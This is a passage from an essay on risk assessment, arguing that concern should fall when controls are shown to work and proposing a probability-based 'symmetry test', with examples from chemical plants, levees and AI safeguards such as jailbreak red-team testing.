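Hazard reduction has drawbacks and limits. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the roads, and its managers can later build the stock up again. A model trained on less information about viruses may be less useful to doctors, and thieves with enough skill and data could train it on what the developer left out. Where the danger is inseparable from the benefit, as with the heat from a reactor's fuel, good controls are the only alternative to giving up the technology.

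### What concern should follow

People who agree on all of these numbers can still disagree about how worried to be. Those who think concern should track residual risk can point out that expected harm is what people actually suffer, and that two technologies with the same expected harm deserve similar attention. This view also rewards owners who maintain their controls. They would gain nothing by doing so if a regulator treated a well-protected plant and a neglected one alike because both handled the same chemicals. The weakness of this view is that residual risk depends on an estimate of q. The owner often supplies that estimate, and q can change without anyone noticing.

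Others would keep concern tied to the hazard when a failure would be irreversible. After an ordinary accident, investigators can find and repair the broken control, so a hidden fault may cause only one accident. If the first accident is a global catastrophe, there may be nobody left to learn from it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related argument that even a low probability of enormous harm from AI requires a serious response. It compares the situation to the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, before which NASA dismissed engineers' warnings.

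A common objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a disaster big enough to outweigh a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI today, but it makes the argument depend on a probability that better controls lower.

Irreversibility is a good reason to demand stronger evidence that a control works and to give more weight to ways around it and to errors in the assessment, but not to ignore the control. If an accident that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A control that cuts the risk tenfold lowers the expected toll to 100, and concern should fall too, although 100 may still be far too many.

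Some decisions depend on the hazard, however good the controls are. A town behind a levee should plan its evacuation for the flood that would follow a breach, and a developer should decide how closely to guard a model's weights based on what a thief could do with them. An assessor can therefore believe the residual risk is low and still argue for expensive precautions against the loss of a control.

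An assessor whose concern never falls, whatever the tests of the controls find, is much harder to defend. The assessor may have good reasons, such as believing that most of the risk bypasses the control or that the tests are too easy. But those beliefs correspond to particular values of b and p, which other people can check. If no test result would change the assessor's concern, that concern is not a response to the evidence about controls.

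### A symmetry test

A simple rule of probability can expose this problem. Before a test, the assessor's estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates they would hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If s is the chance that the control passes,

estimate now = s × (estimate after a pass) + (1 − s) × (estimate after a failure)

Rearranging this gives

s × (fall after a pass) = (1 − s) × (rise after a failure)

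If failing a test would raise the assessor's concern, passing it has to lower that concern. The less likely result should have the larger effect.

The right response to a test depends on how well it distinguishes improved controls from unimproved ones. In the worked example, the estimated risk before use tripled was 35.2% of the old risk, with an 80% chance that the improvement was real.

| Test | Chance of a pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
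|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 80% | 19.0% | 100% |
| Passes 95% of improved controls and 30% of unimproved ones | 82% | 24.9% | 82.0% |
| Passes all improved controls and 95% of unimproved ones | 99% | 34.5% | 100% |

The last row shows why a critic need not react equally to a pass and a failure. Nearly every control passes the test, so a pass lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point, while a failure returns it to the old level. A critic who thinks the test is that easy could be consistent in reacting little to a pass and strongly to a failure. They should then be able to describe a harder test and say how far a pass on it would lower their concern.

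Before anyone runs the test, the assessor writes down how far each possible result would move the risk estimate. For an AI safeguard, the assessor might write that the estimate will fall from 35% to 25% of the old risk if expert testers search for a month and find no universal jailbreak, and rise to 82% if they find one.

The rule also applies to developers. A company that would announce a pass as proof of safety should say in advance how much a failure would raise its estimate of the risk. If it fixes the weakness after a failure, the repaired safeguard is a new control and needs a new test with its own figures.

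Assessors can revise the figures they wrote down if something unexpected happens. Testers may discover that the control faces far more demands than anyone thought, which is evidence about h, or that the test equipment was faulty. An assessor who discards a result because of faulty equipment should be able to show that they would have checked the equipment just as carefully after the opposite result.
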